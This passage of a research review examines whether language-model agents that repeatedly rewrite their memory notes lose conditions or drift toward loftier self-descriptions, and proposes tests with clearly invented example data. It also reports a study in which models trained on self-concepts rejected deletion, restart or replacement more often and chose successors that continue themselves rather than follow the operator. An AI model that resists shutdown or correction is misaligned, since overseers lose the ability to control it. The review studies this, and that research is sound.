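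Deleting "high-level" from a prompt wouldn't make it neutral. "Insights" still implies something beyond the record, "summarise" means leaving out detail, and a file headed "Who You Are" is a place to list traits. A test therefore has to use several wordings with the same model and the same log, including one that requests only the steps the model took, and compare the levels of the answers.

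## What is lost when language models rewrite their records again and again?

An agent that works for months may rewrite its notes hundreds of times, using each version as the starting point for the next. Small losses can add up. In Du's example, the instruction about the production database survived one summary but not three. If rewriting also pushes descriptions upward, later versions should contain more about purposes and less about mechanics than earlier ones.

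### A news story retold 100 times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested repeated rewriting with a version of the telephone game. They wrote a 195-word news story about the city of Riverside spending $4.7 million to renovate three libraries, and marked 26 facts in it. They gave the story to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the first step, then got the result and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

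On average, about 8.8 of the 26 facts survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and by the end the story was only about 50 words long. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the sum of money and the quantities usually survived. People's names, dates and the result of the council's vote survived a quarter to half of the time. Most of the percentages, quotations, claims and hedges (such as "likely to increase") disappeared, typically within three steps.

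Concrete particulars can therefore outlast the qualifications around them. A text that still gives the city and the price but has lost its hedges and evidence has lost detail without rising in level. The story's one description of a larger purpose survived poorly. The library director called the investment "a turning point for public education", which passes the by-test, since a city can improve public education by renovating its libraries. The retellings seem to have kept what the city was doing and dropped what it hoped to achieve, which is the opposite of upward drift. But this is weak evidence, because it rests on one quotation in one story, few quotations lasted, and the prompt had told the model to leave out whatever it considered unimportant.

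Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims may look certain by the end of a chain. In this story, however, the claims disappeared about as fast as the hedges, so the model may often have dropped doubtful claims altogether. For their second experiment, they wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 retellings, all ten scored close to 4.4 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. The tentative versions had become more confident, but the overconfident ones had become less so.

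A third experiment began with a balanced account of three views on data privacy. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived the rewriting, and the share of texts that acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. Instructional phrases such as "must balance" became nearly three times as common, although the texts still rarely took a side. A report of what people think had partly turned into advice. The same change in an agent's notes would turn a record of what the agent did into instructions for what to do.

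### Do people lose the same things?

People also leave things out when they summarise, so it helps to compare models' summaries with theirs. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models. They looked for three kinds of generalisation: applying a result to a whole category of people instead of those in the study, putting it in the present tense instead of the past, and turning it into a recommendation.

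Experts had also summarised 100 of the medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The odds of finding at least one of these generalisations were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made the problem worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a generalisation, compared with 65 of the model's summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request that told it to avoid inaccuracies. A summary needs fewer details but not wider claims, so these results are some evidence that the models themselves tend to generalise. However, the tendency is toward category generalisation. "The treatment helps patients" covers more people than "the treatment helped these patients", but it doesn't add any information about why anyone gave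 the treatment.

Not every model behaved this way. Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the comparison with experts included only GPT models and DeepSeek. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better or worse. The experts may also have followed editorial rules that the models were not given, which would make the comparison less fair.

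### Getting worse at solved puzzles

Each of those summaries rewrote somebody else's work once. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents repeatedly rewrite lessons from past tasks and then have to use them. They call rewriting many records into fewer, more general ones *consolidation*.

Their clearest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles that it had already solved without notes, this time with the correct solutions provided, and updated its notes after each one. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the body this is roughly the success rate.) When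 the model wrote its notes from all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved all or nearly all of them.

In one example, GPT-5.4 had a single entry left in its notes after ten rounds with 19 puzzles of six types. The entry described how to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The model then received a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. It followed the entry, produced an empty grid and failed all ten test cases, although it passed all ten without notes.

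The fall from 100% to 53% probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose the 19 puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model had solved in at least five of ten runs without notes. It averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten, which is still a large drop. After just one round, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten attempts. If it had an even chance of solving a given puzzle, it would fail all ten attempts only about once in a thousand times. The advantage of writing notes in a single pass also shrank, to 70.0% compared with 55.8%, when the researchers repeated the 19-puzzle experiment ten times.

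The problem also appeared on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where an agent succeeded 64% of the time with notes based on 8 past purchases but only 20% with notes based on 128, no better than with no notes at all. Its success rate stayed much higher with raw records of the same purchases. Text length doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding the puzzle prompts to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

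Zhang and colleagues also gave a coding agent full control of its notes, including the power to revise and delete them, and tried it with four different models. These were its scores on 50 puzzles:

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

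Some decline is almost guaranteed when researchers compare the best of many scores with the last one, and GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle better than its score without notes. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. Two models ended up worse than without notes, one ended up the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead. Letting an agent manage its own notes therefore doesn't reliably prevent the decline, but it doesn't always leave the agent worse off than it would be without them.

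### How a lesson loses its conditions

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways notes go wrong. The model may group tasks that need different solutions and write one lesson for all of them. It may drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. It may also write a lesson that fits the examples it has but fails on slight variations, if it is given only a narrow range of examples.

The loss of conditions is the most relevant to self-descriptions, because a lesson without its conditions seems to apply always. The researchers found an example in ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks that Shinn and colleagues used. One of its six task types is to examine an object under a desk lamp. After 20 rounds of rewriting, the notes still tied the lamp to that task. After 200 rounds, 21 of the 38 entries contained an instruction to light the target with the desk lamp in every task. The largest of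 the three models that used these notes completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final notes, and 19 without notes.

The rewriting also changed the stated purpose of turning on the lamp. An agent examines an object by lighting it, so in action identification theory "examining the object" is the higher-level description and "turning on the lamp" the lower one. The rewritten entries kept the lamp but replaced the examination with a new purpose, improving visibility and reducing wandering. This is a little like the patient in psychoanalysis who remembers what he did and adopts a purpose he never had. It is only one example, from a small model (GPT-5-nano), and nobody has checked how often such substitutions happen.

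Another ALFWorld entry started as advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another. By the 80th round it had become advice to take the simplest action that advances the current subgoal, and by the 200th it was similar advice that would suit any task. Its main fault is that it no longer helps the agent choose what to do. The change is arguably a rise under the by-test, since an agent advances its subgoal by using a lamp, but an entry that fits every goal doesn't give the agent a new one.

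A lesson that omits a condition can do harm even when the rest of it is sensible. One WebShop entry recommended turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable" or saying when to stop. When the researchers deleted only this entry, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. They ran each version only once, so the exact numbers may not hold, but the change in behaviour closely matches what the entry left out.

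To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its puzzle notes:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| see existing entries but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| add and delete entries but not reword them | 64.0% |
| add entries without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

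They conclude that rewriting existing entries is the most harmful step, but the table supports this only weakly. Forbidding rewriting, with no other change, raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is about the normal variation between runs. Hiding the existing entries then added another 20 points. When the model received eight examples at a time instead of one, hiding the entries didn't help, so that gain depends on how often the model updates its notes.

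If the effect of hiding the entries is real, the wording of earlier notes affects later notes even when the model sees the same new evidence. This matters for upward drift because a purpose or trait that appeared in an early entry could spread in the same way, without any new action to support it.

### Keeping the raw record

Agents don't always choose to generalise. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let agents decide whether to keep the raw record of a puzzle and its solution, delete it, or consolidate it into a lesson. The agents kept raw records by default, soon filled the space available for them, and wrote relatively few lessons.

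This is evidence against a built-in tendency toward abstraction like the one Vallacher and Wegner proposed for people. Concrete records and general lessons were both available, and the agents mostly chose the concrete records. The rate of consolidation rose from 18.5% to 46% when the agents received 32 examples at a time instead of eight, so the preference wasn't fixed. The researchers suggest that a larger batch makes it easier to see which puzzles belong together, which would mean that the agents generalised more when they had better grounds for it.

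Still, choosing what to store is different from describing oneself. A raw record included working code that might help with the next puzzle, so an agent could prefer it for practical reasons and still give a lofty answer when asked about its purpose. Free choice also didn't always improve results. After 400 steps, agents that chose freely scored higher than agents that had to consolidate when they received one example at a time (49.0% to 43.2%), but lower when they received eight at a time (39.8% to 47.8%).

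The prompts also explain some of the generalising in these experiments. One prompt for writing puzzle notes asked for "high-level algorithmic strategies", much as Park and colleagues' prompts asked for "high-level insights". Another, for simulated science tasks, recommended lessons that would carry over to related problems and allowed narrow ones only when the evidence strongly suggested them. A model that drops the conditions from a lesson after such instructions may be taking them too far. None of the experiments compared these prompts with one that put the conditions first.

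A different kind of prompt for the model that solves the puzzles did reduce the damage. The researchers found it with an automatic search, and it raised accuracy with the damaged notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. Its instructions were to work out the rule from the examples first and to ignore the notes if they conflicted with the model's reasoning. Part of the harm therefore comes from the model relying too much on bad notes.

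### When a deleted rule comes back

An agent may relearn a bad rule from its own log after the rule is deleted. Suppose an agent stores a rule to remove any function that looks unused, and follows it for a week. A developer notices and erases the rule, but the log still lists the week's deletions. The next time the agent draws lessons from its log, it may well write the same rule again.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term *error reproduction* for an error that passes from a stored rule to the agent's actions, then to the record of those actions, and then to a new rule. This is a version of the cycle Wegner and colleagues described, in which descriptions guide actions and actions suggest new descriptions.

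The direct evidence that this happens is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records the agent produced while flagged rules were in use, by as much as 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old rules and the new ones look harmful. The researchers don't report how many rules were in each group, and they acknowledge that the association can't establish a cause.

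They have better evidence that storing rules can do harm. Their own design keeps the raw records, writes guidance for a task when it seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards. In four comparisons, agents that discarded their guidance succeeded 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points more often than agents that stored it. This difference could arise without error reproduction, because a stored rule could be wrong for the next task. Discarding the guidance also doesn't fully prevent error reproduction, since the guidance still affects the record of what the agent did.

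General rules can help a model when they are correct. In a separate test on 30 tasks, a model succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. With so few tasks, the difference between 23% and 20% means little, but the gain from correct rules is large enough to explain why developers want agents to write them.

### From a missing condition to a standing aim

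The notes in these experiments were about solving puzzles, buying products and heating food, and the retold texts were about libraries, sweeteners and privacy. None of these texts described the agent that wrote it, and nobody rated successive versions with the by-test. The experiments therefore give good evidence that repeated rewriting can remove conditions, but they don't show whether it adds purposes or traits.

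Losing a condition could still change how an agent's self-description reads. "The agent deletes unused functions when the user asks for a cleanup" describes a response to requests. Without its last seven words, the same sentence describes a habit, or even a standing job. The level stays the same, since deleting functions is just as mechanical as before. Rating only the level would therefore not capture the change, so a study of self-descriptions also needs to track who asked for the work and when.

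In their puzzle experiments, Zhang and colleagues saved the notes after each update, along with pointers from each entry to the ones it replaced. Raters who didn't know the order of the versions could judge whether each one described a higher purpose, covered more cases or had lost a condition. The same method would work for an agent's notes about itself.

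## Do language models restate their acts as higher aims when they reflect?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would have a language model describe the same acts several times, without prompting it for purposes, and have raters judge the level of each description. Some recent studies come fairly close, but they either prompted for higher-level statements or didn't measure the level.

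### What would count as upward drift?

Descriptions drift upward only if the acts they describe stay the same. An agent that moves from fixing typos to redesigning a database can describe its work in grander terms without drift, because the work has changed. The later descriptions must also add purposes or effects that pass the by-test and aren't already in the log. If the log records that a user wanted the project ready for a demonstration, an agent that mentions the demonstration is only repeating the log.

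In each round, the model would need to see both the log and its own previous description. If it saw only the log and the same prompt every time, its tenth description would not be systematically higher-level than its first. Without the log, it might use more general language because it no longer had the details.

Five sets of descriptions would help to show where any rise comes from:

- A neutral prompt, such as "Describe what the agent did", in several wordings, shows what the model writes when nobody asks for purposes.
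- A "why" prompt asks for the purpose of each act and shows how far descriptions of this log can rise.
- A "how" prompt asks for the steps, so any purposes that accumulate here go beyond the model's instructions.
- A length-matched summary has the model shorten the log to the same number of words as the neutral description, keeping as many particulars as it can. This shows how much of the rise comes from shortening alone.
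- A group of people describes the same logs under the neutral prompt. If they add the same purposes, the logs may simply make those purposes obvious.

These people would be describing somebody else's acts, but action identification theory is about how people describe their own. A second group could carry out the tasks and then describe what they did.

### Scoring an invented example

The log, the descriptions and all the numbers in this example are invented. An agent that handles orders for a shop has three entries in its log:

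1. The agent moved the delivery date of order 218 from 3 May to 5 May.
2. The agent emailed the customer the new date.
3. The agent refunded the £4 delivery fee for order 219.

A description could lose seven particulars: two order numbers, two dates, the email, the refund and its amount. The model describes the log four times. Raters compare the first version with the log and each later version with the one before it:

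| Version | New purposes | New traits | New general rules | Details lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The agent moved order 218 from 3 May to 5 May, emailed the customer and refunded the £4 fee for order 219." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. "The agent kept a customer informed about a delay and refunded a fee." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3. "The agent informs customers whenever an order is late." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
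| 4. "The agent is considerate and protects customers' trust." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Version 2 adds a purpose, because the agent kept the customer informed by sending an email. Version 3 turns a single case into a rule but adds no purpose. In version 4, "protects customers' trust" passes the by-test, because the agent protects trust by telling people about delays, but "considerate" is a trait rather than a purpose. A rater who asked only whether each version was more abstract than the last would probably record three rises, although the level rose only in versions 2 and 4.

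Developers often want agents to produce general rules, so these need to be counted separately from higher aims. Luo and colleagues describe memory systems that work out where a policy stops applying by comparing successful and failed attempts. A rule learned this way could be useful and accurate without giving the agent a new purpose.

The raters should also record whether each new purpose is true. The log contains no evidence that the email increased the customer's trust in the shop.

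Now suppose that researchers ran many such logs through all five conditions and counted everything that the descriptions added or lost after the first version. These are invented averages per log:

| Condition | New purposes | New traits | New general rules | Details lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral prompt | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| "why" prompt | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| "how" prompt | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
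| length-matched summary | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| people, neutral prompt | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

With these numbers, shortening would account for about a third of the purposes under the neutral prompt (0.5 of 1.4). The other 0.9 would be evidence that the model adds purposes without being asked. People also added 0.9, so the model would be doing what people do, but more of it. The general rules would not be evidence of a similar tendency, since the summaries contained almost as many. The results under the "how" prompt would show that developers could stop the model from adding purposes by asking for steps.

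### Asking a model why or how

Yoo and Lee (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Abstract Thinking Patterns*, used several of these controls for a different task. They had two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model write short essays on 136 topics from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Some prompts directed the model to the reasons behind the task, and others to specific strategies for doing it. Another asked it to think step by step, and a neutral prompt was "Solve the following task." A program then rated how concrete each essay was, from 0 to 5.

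On average, the "why" prompts produced less concrete essays than the "how" prompts. The difference was statistically significant in two of four comparisons: short prompts with the smaller model (p = .028) and long prompts with the larger one (p = .015). Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for four tests, which requires p < .0125. The effect is plausible, but this evidence for it is fairly weak and comes from models far behind current ones.

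Essays written after the neutral prompt were also more concrete than those written after the "why" prompts. Yoo and Lee took this to support their view that training skews language models toward concrete thinking, but the difference could equally mean that the "why" prompts made the essays more abstract. They would have needed essays by people on the same topics to find out whether a model's default is unusually concrete.

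Other research suggests that the default is instead abstract. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How ChatGPT bias affects product recommendations*, Samuel Kirshner repeatedly asked GPT-4 questions about buying and selling and found that it prioritised desirability over feasibility. Construal level theory associates desirability with "why" and feasibility with "how". Cahalane and Kirshner (2025), in *ChatGPT and CLT*, cite recent studies as showing that ChatGPT interprets text abstractly.

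These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the models, tasks and measures all differ. A model could well recommend a camera for its beautiful pictures and then describe its own work as a list of file edits. A default in either direction also wouldn't show whether a model's descriptions shift toward higher aims when it repeats them.

### From student journals to core values

*Cognitive Twins* (Hwang, Ilyasa and colleagues, 2026) explicitly relates a rise in the level of machine-written descriptions to action identification theory. The seven-week study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn students' journals into layered profiles of how they think. It included 40 information technology students at a university in Yogyakarta, Indonesia.

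The model first extracted single events from the journals, recording what happened, when, where, with whom, why and how. It then built four layers above these events, which covered behavioural patterns, routines, reasoning about goals, and core values. An average profile had 73 patterns but only 18 core values, and each statement in the top three layers drew on about three statements from the layer below.

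Hwang and colleagues measured two changes across these four layers:

| Layer | Word overlap with the journals | Topic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| patterns | 0.114 | 0.436 |
| routines | 0.046 | 0.541 |
| reasoning about goals | 0.012 | 0.626 |
| core values | 0.007 | 0.626 |

Word overlap is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Topic coherence measures how reliably a topic's words occur together. Hwang and colleagues wrote that the fall in overlap matches the shift described in action identification theory, from how someone does something to why it matters.

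Neither number measures that movement. Overlap falls whenever a model uses different words, including when it replaces one mechanical description with another. It also tends to fall when one text is much shorter than the other, so having fewer statements in the upper layers may have contributed, though it couldn't explain the whole fall, because overlap fell about sixteenfold and the number of statements only fourfold. Coherence can rise because a model reuses stock phrases. It also stopped rising before the last layer, which was supposed to be the most abstract.

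The published example of one student's profile gives a better idea of what changed. These are shortened versions of one line of statements in it:

| Layer | Statement about the student | Change from the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| event | did overdue assignments on Monday night to clear a backlog before a lecture | |
| pattern | regularly works late at night to ensure the quality of the work | a general rule and a new purpose |
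| routine | treats finishing the work as a fixed point in the day | a broader rule |
| reasoning | puts quality ahead of a regular schedule | a claim about priorities |
| core value | sees quality as the ultimate proof of being in control | a claim about values |

The event already had a purpose, to clear the backlog. In the next layer, the model replaced that purpose with another, quality. After that, it mostly shifted from describing what the student does to describing what kind of person the student is. The profile becomes more abstract at every step, but only one step clearly adds a purpose to an act.

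The prompts asked for all of this. They named the layers and listed keywords for each, such as "Goal" and "Priority" for the third and "Core Values" and "Motivation" for the fourth. Another prompt required insights to be "abstract and model-level". In its example, the model was to write that the user relies on outside organisational support to reduce anxiety, rather than that the user uses a calendar. The study is good evidence that a model can move from events to values on request. It can't show that a model would do so unprompted, and the model was describing the students' acts rather than its own.

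The students rated statements about themselves on a five-point scale, and their average agreement fell from 4.42 for patterns to 4.07 for core values. They still mostly agreed with the highest layer, but this may partly be because it was hard to dispute. One student didn't know what to change because the higher statements always seemed as if they might be partly true. Another didn't feel confident editing them because they "sounded important and abstract". After the students answered questions about their profiles and the model revised the profiles, accuracy at the two highest layers hardly changed. People who review an agent's notes about itself may have the same difficulty, because they can check "edited line 40" against the file but have little to check "values reliability" against.

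### Agents that can rewrite their own profiles

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to letting agents decide whether to change how they describe themselves. In it, 25 characters shared a simulated desert without enough water for everyone. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, generated each character's actions. The characters could move, trade, talk, attack one another or loot the dead, and they died if their water ran out.

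Each character had two profiles covering values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One was fixed. The other began as a copy, which the agent could revise only during reflections. An importance threshold triggered each reflection, as in Park and colleagues' simulated town. The characters ranged from deeply helpful (a medic who won't refuse aid to the dying) to ruthless (a raider who despises weakness).

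The researchers ran the simulation 12 times. In nine pilot runs of up to 300 turns, they varied how fast the characters lost water. In three shorter runs of 40 turns, they varied the threshold for reflection:

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Net new boundaries protecting others, ruthless characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | +2 |
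| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 0 |

Only 8 of 75 agents changed their profiles in these runs, once each. A lower threshold, which gives agents more chances to reflect, led to more and earlier revisions. Changes were somewhat more common in the three pilot runs that the paper breaks down, where 17 of 75 agents changed their moral boundaries.

Most agents left their self-descriptions alone, but this is weaker evidence against a strong upward tendency than it seems, because the reflection prompt encouraged them to. Agents were asked for "higher-level conclusions" but also told that most reflections change nothing and that this was the expected outcome. Many characters also died early. Hale, a water trader, died before reflecting in six of his nine pilot runs. The paper doesn't report how many reflections left a profile unchanged, so we can't calculate how often agents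 revised their profiles when they had the chance.

The direction of the changes is harder to summarise. Across the nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompts never mentioned self-deception, but they showed each agent its old and current profiles and asked whether it had changed, which may have encouraged this kind of confession. Ng and colleagues identified the group only after looking at the data.

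There was less evidence that ruthless characters became kinder. In one pilot run, they gained nine boundaries overall, but a net of only one that protects other people. The researchers suggest that the model's training to be helpful and harmless might explain such additions, but they didn't run a version without assigned characters, which they would need to test this.

None of these results shows a rise in level. Most of the reported changes concern what an agent promises not to do, and the by-test doesn't apply to promises because they don't describe past acts. Some are general rules, and Hale's profile gained a trait when he began describing himself as "capable of self-deception", but these are changes in content rather than level.

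A few of the new boundaries even discourage upward redescription. An agent that stays put for ten turns can say that it is pursuing a strategy by waiting, which passes the by-test. An agent that refuses to "rationalize inaction as strategy" rejects that higher description and returns to the lower one. It is unclear whether the agent kept to this in its later notes.

The researchers counted changes only in the moral boundaries, but a new purpose would more likely appear under goals. They also saved the profiles at intervals in the shorter runs, so raters could read these in random order and check whether "get everyone who follows me to the next water alive" turned into something larger, such as rebuilding civilisation. Because the agents' experiences differed between reflections, the raters would still need to compare descriptions of the same events. An agent with a plain log and no assigned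 character would be a better subject, since these characters started with high-level goals and dramatic life stories.

### Interviews based on a trait profile

Some studies of self-description can't reveal drift because they give the model its conclusion in advance. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, for example, Liu (2026) simulated groups of five identical agents that moved between four states: calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. This part of the study used no language model. "Reflection" was a calculation that made an agent more likely to return to a state if that state had suited its randomly changing needs. Over 600 steps, the agents settled into different states, while control agents whose reflections had no effect remained similar.

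Liu then interviewed the agents through the language model DeepSeek-Chat, and their answers sounded distinct. One agent called itself "the impulsive one", and another described a steady, cooperative nature. Over ten runs per condition, the average word overlap between agents' answers was 0.267, compared with 0.391 for the control agents. Liu concluded that the different first-person voices were a robust property of the design.

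But the first agent's prompt included a profile with an impulsive dominant disposition and a risk-taking score of 0.92, along with an instruction to stay consistent with that profile. The control agents all received profiles with no dominant disposition and scores near the middle, so their answers resembled one another. Liu had earlier produced the same pattern (0.57 compared with 0.77) with a simple program that turned the profiles into sentences and had no ability to reflect.

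The model had no log of what the agents had done, so it had no acts to redescribe and no need to infer a trait. But it did add to the first agent's story. That agent's profile recorded only that its disposition had changed once, at step 7. When the interviewer asked whether an experience had changed it, the model wrote, "Whatever happened around then knocked me into this impulsive mode." The simulation contained no such event, only a random process. The question led the model to supply an explanation, and a reflection prompt that asks an agent what its work has taught it could do the same.

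The study would be more informative if the researcher gave the model a list of an agent's actions instead of the profile and asked only what the agent did. If the answers still described a personality, the model itself would have inferred it from the actions.

### Can software rate the level?

A proper test would produce thousands of descriptions. Rating their concreteness automatically would save people a lot of work, and automatic ratings agree well with human ones. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, had GPT-4o rate 62,889 English expressions from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). Its ratings correlated at about 0.8 with people's. The researchers estimated the reliability of the human ratings at 0.84, so there was little room for a higher correlation.

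Agreement was lower for common idioms, at 0.56, partly because most had similar ratings. GPT-4o also gave more extreme scores than people did, and its scores clustered around whole numbers. Martínez and colleagues therefore suggest that ranks may be safer than raw scores. Newer models may do better on all these points.

Better concreteness ratings still wouldn't measure the level at which an act is described. "Moving a finger" and "ringing the bell" are both easy to picture, yet the second is the higher-level description. In Anscombe's example, a man poisons a household by moving his arm to work a pump, and poisoning people is hardly an abstract idea. The mismatch could be worse in software, where the mechanics are often abstract and the effects concrete. An agent might keep a hospital's lights on by changing a variable's type. The concreteness score would probably fall as the description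 moved down to the variable, and a researcher who relied on it would mistakenly record a move to a higher level.

Rating sentences one at a time is also a problem because the by-test needs two descriptions of the same act, and often some knowledge of the circumstances. *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of inferences about what is typical, includes a prompt that has a language model decide whether a statement describes an abstract action. In its examples, "Mary gets Linda a job" counts as abstract and "Mary gets Linda a glass of water" doesn't. That distinction may suit the study, but neither description is higher than the other, since Mary doesn't do one by doing the other.

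A language model could apply the by-test if it were given the log and both descriptions and asked whether the agent did one thing by doing the other. Researchers would have to check a good sample of its answers against those of human raters, who shouldn't know which prompt or round a description came from. The model that wrote the descriptions shouldn't also judge them, because it may be biased toward accepting the purposes it added.

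Concreteness ratings could still help researchers count lost details and pick out descriptions that deserve a closer look. Automatic pleasantness ratings might be even more useful. Calderon and colleagues found that the higher-level answers on the standard human questionnaire also sounded nicer, so a model could seem to drift upward because it prefers agreeable language. GPT-4o's pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.90 with one large set of human ratings for single words, so researchers could use similar ratings to check whether a model adds unwelcome effects, such as "annoyed the customer", as readily as flattering ones.

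## Do self-descriptions steer what a model does next?

An agent's note that it "keeps the project healthy" does little harm if it never affects the agent's work. Action identification theory predicts that such a description would affect what a person does, because the description someone has in mind guides the action. The coffee drinkers who had struggled with an awkward cup even seemed to carry a new description over to a different activity, setting the volume of some music. A language model, however, might write lofty notes without changing how it edits.

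Text in a model's input usually affects its output. It is harder to tell whether a sentence that only describes the model, without telling it to do anything, can change what it does.

### Training models on what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this with five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained separate copies of each model to give one of five answers to the question of what it means by "I":

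- its weights, meaning the file of trained parameters
- the instance, meaning the process now running and its current context
- its family, meaning the whole series of related models
- its goal, meaning the outcome it is working to bring about
- its preferences, meaning its stable dispositions

Each answer came with rules about when that self continues and when it ends. Copies in the weights group, for example, learned that they end when their exact parameters no longer exist anywhere.

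The training data for each group consisted of 1,200 question-and-answer pairs. Another model, Opus 5, checked that no pair stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action, made a value judgement, or claimed consciousness. The training data therefore contained no instructions to object to anything.

The researchers then presented each copy with changes to a record-checking system that it was supposedly running. An operator proposed to delete its parameters, restart its process, retire its model series, replace its objective or replace its preferences. The work would get done equally well either way, and the operator left the decision to the model. Hao and Ho reported that each group rejected the change that would end its own "I" more often than the original models did. The rises they reported are in the first column of figures, in percentage points:

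| "I" refers to | Reported rise | Rise recalculated from the rates for each model | Recalculated without gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| instance | 52 | 32 | 29 |
| family | 27 | 43 | 41 |
| goal | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| preferences | 24 | −6 | 0 |

The reported rises don't match the rates the paper lists for each model. They are much closer to the gap between each group and the other four trained groups, so the paper may have mislabelled the comparison. Measured against the original models, the effect is still substantial for weights, instance and family. The rate for preferences could hardly rise, because the original models already rejected that change 97% of the time. They rejected a new goal 69% of the time, but that figure is uncertain because the original gpt-oss reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 answers about the goal, which is why the last column leaves it out.

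Training usually lowered a group's resistance to changes that would not end its own "I". Resistance fell in 14 of the 20 such combinations of group and change. For example, the family group approved the deletion of its parameters 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. The clearest exception was the retirement of the model series, which the instance and preferences groups each rejected about 33 percentage points more often than the original models did.

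The models also seemed to apply the definitions they had learned. Copies in the weights group agreed to the operator's proposal to shut them down and delete their parameters 74% of the time if an identical deployment would take over, but only 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models agreed 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. A general dislike of being shut down wouldn't explain why the choice of replacement affected the weights group's answers so much.

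The filter kept preferences out of the new training data, but it couldn't remove those the models had learned earlier. Human writing describes many people who don't want their lives to end, and a model that learns "I end when these parameters are gone" may connect that fact to their preference. If so, a plain description can change a model's choices by linking something new to a preference it already has. An agent's notes might work the same way. "I keep this project healthy" doesn't include the idea that unused code is bad, but the model was probably trained on text by many programmers who think so.

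The goal group is the most relevant to upward drift because it learned to identify with what it was trying to bring about. It had the smallest reported effect in this test, but the effect was larger in a scenario where the model configured its own successor. There, the goal group chose to train the successor as a continuation of itself in 44% of answers, compared with 4% for the original models, which nearly always chose a successor that took instructions from the operator.

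Hao and Ho trained these descriptions into the models' parameters, whereas a reflecting agent writes a description in a file and reads it later. None of the five descriptions came from a record of what the model had done, so the by-test doesn't apply to them. The models also chose only between options in hypothetical situations, and the researchers trained each variant once. The study is good evidence that self-descriptions can change models' hypothetical choices, but it doesn't show that they change what agents do.

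### Editing a self-description and changing it back

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, reported a small experiment with a self-description that the model read as text. The original version described the agent as careful, thorough and aware of uncertainty, and the edited version as concise, decisive and action-oriented. GPT-4.1 mini then gave advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to release a software fix after only a quick test. The related model GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7. (Both models are far behind current ones.)

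| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | none | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| edited | none | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
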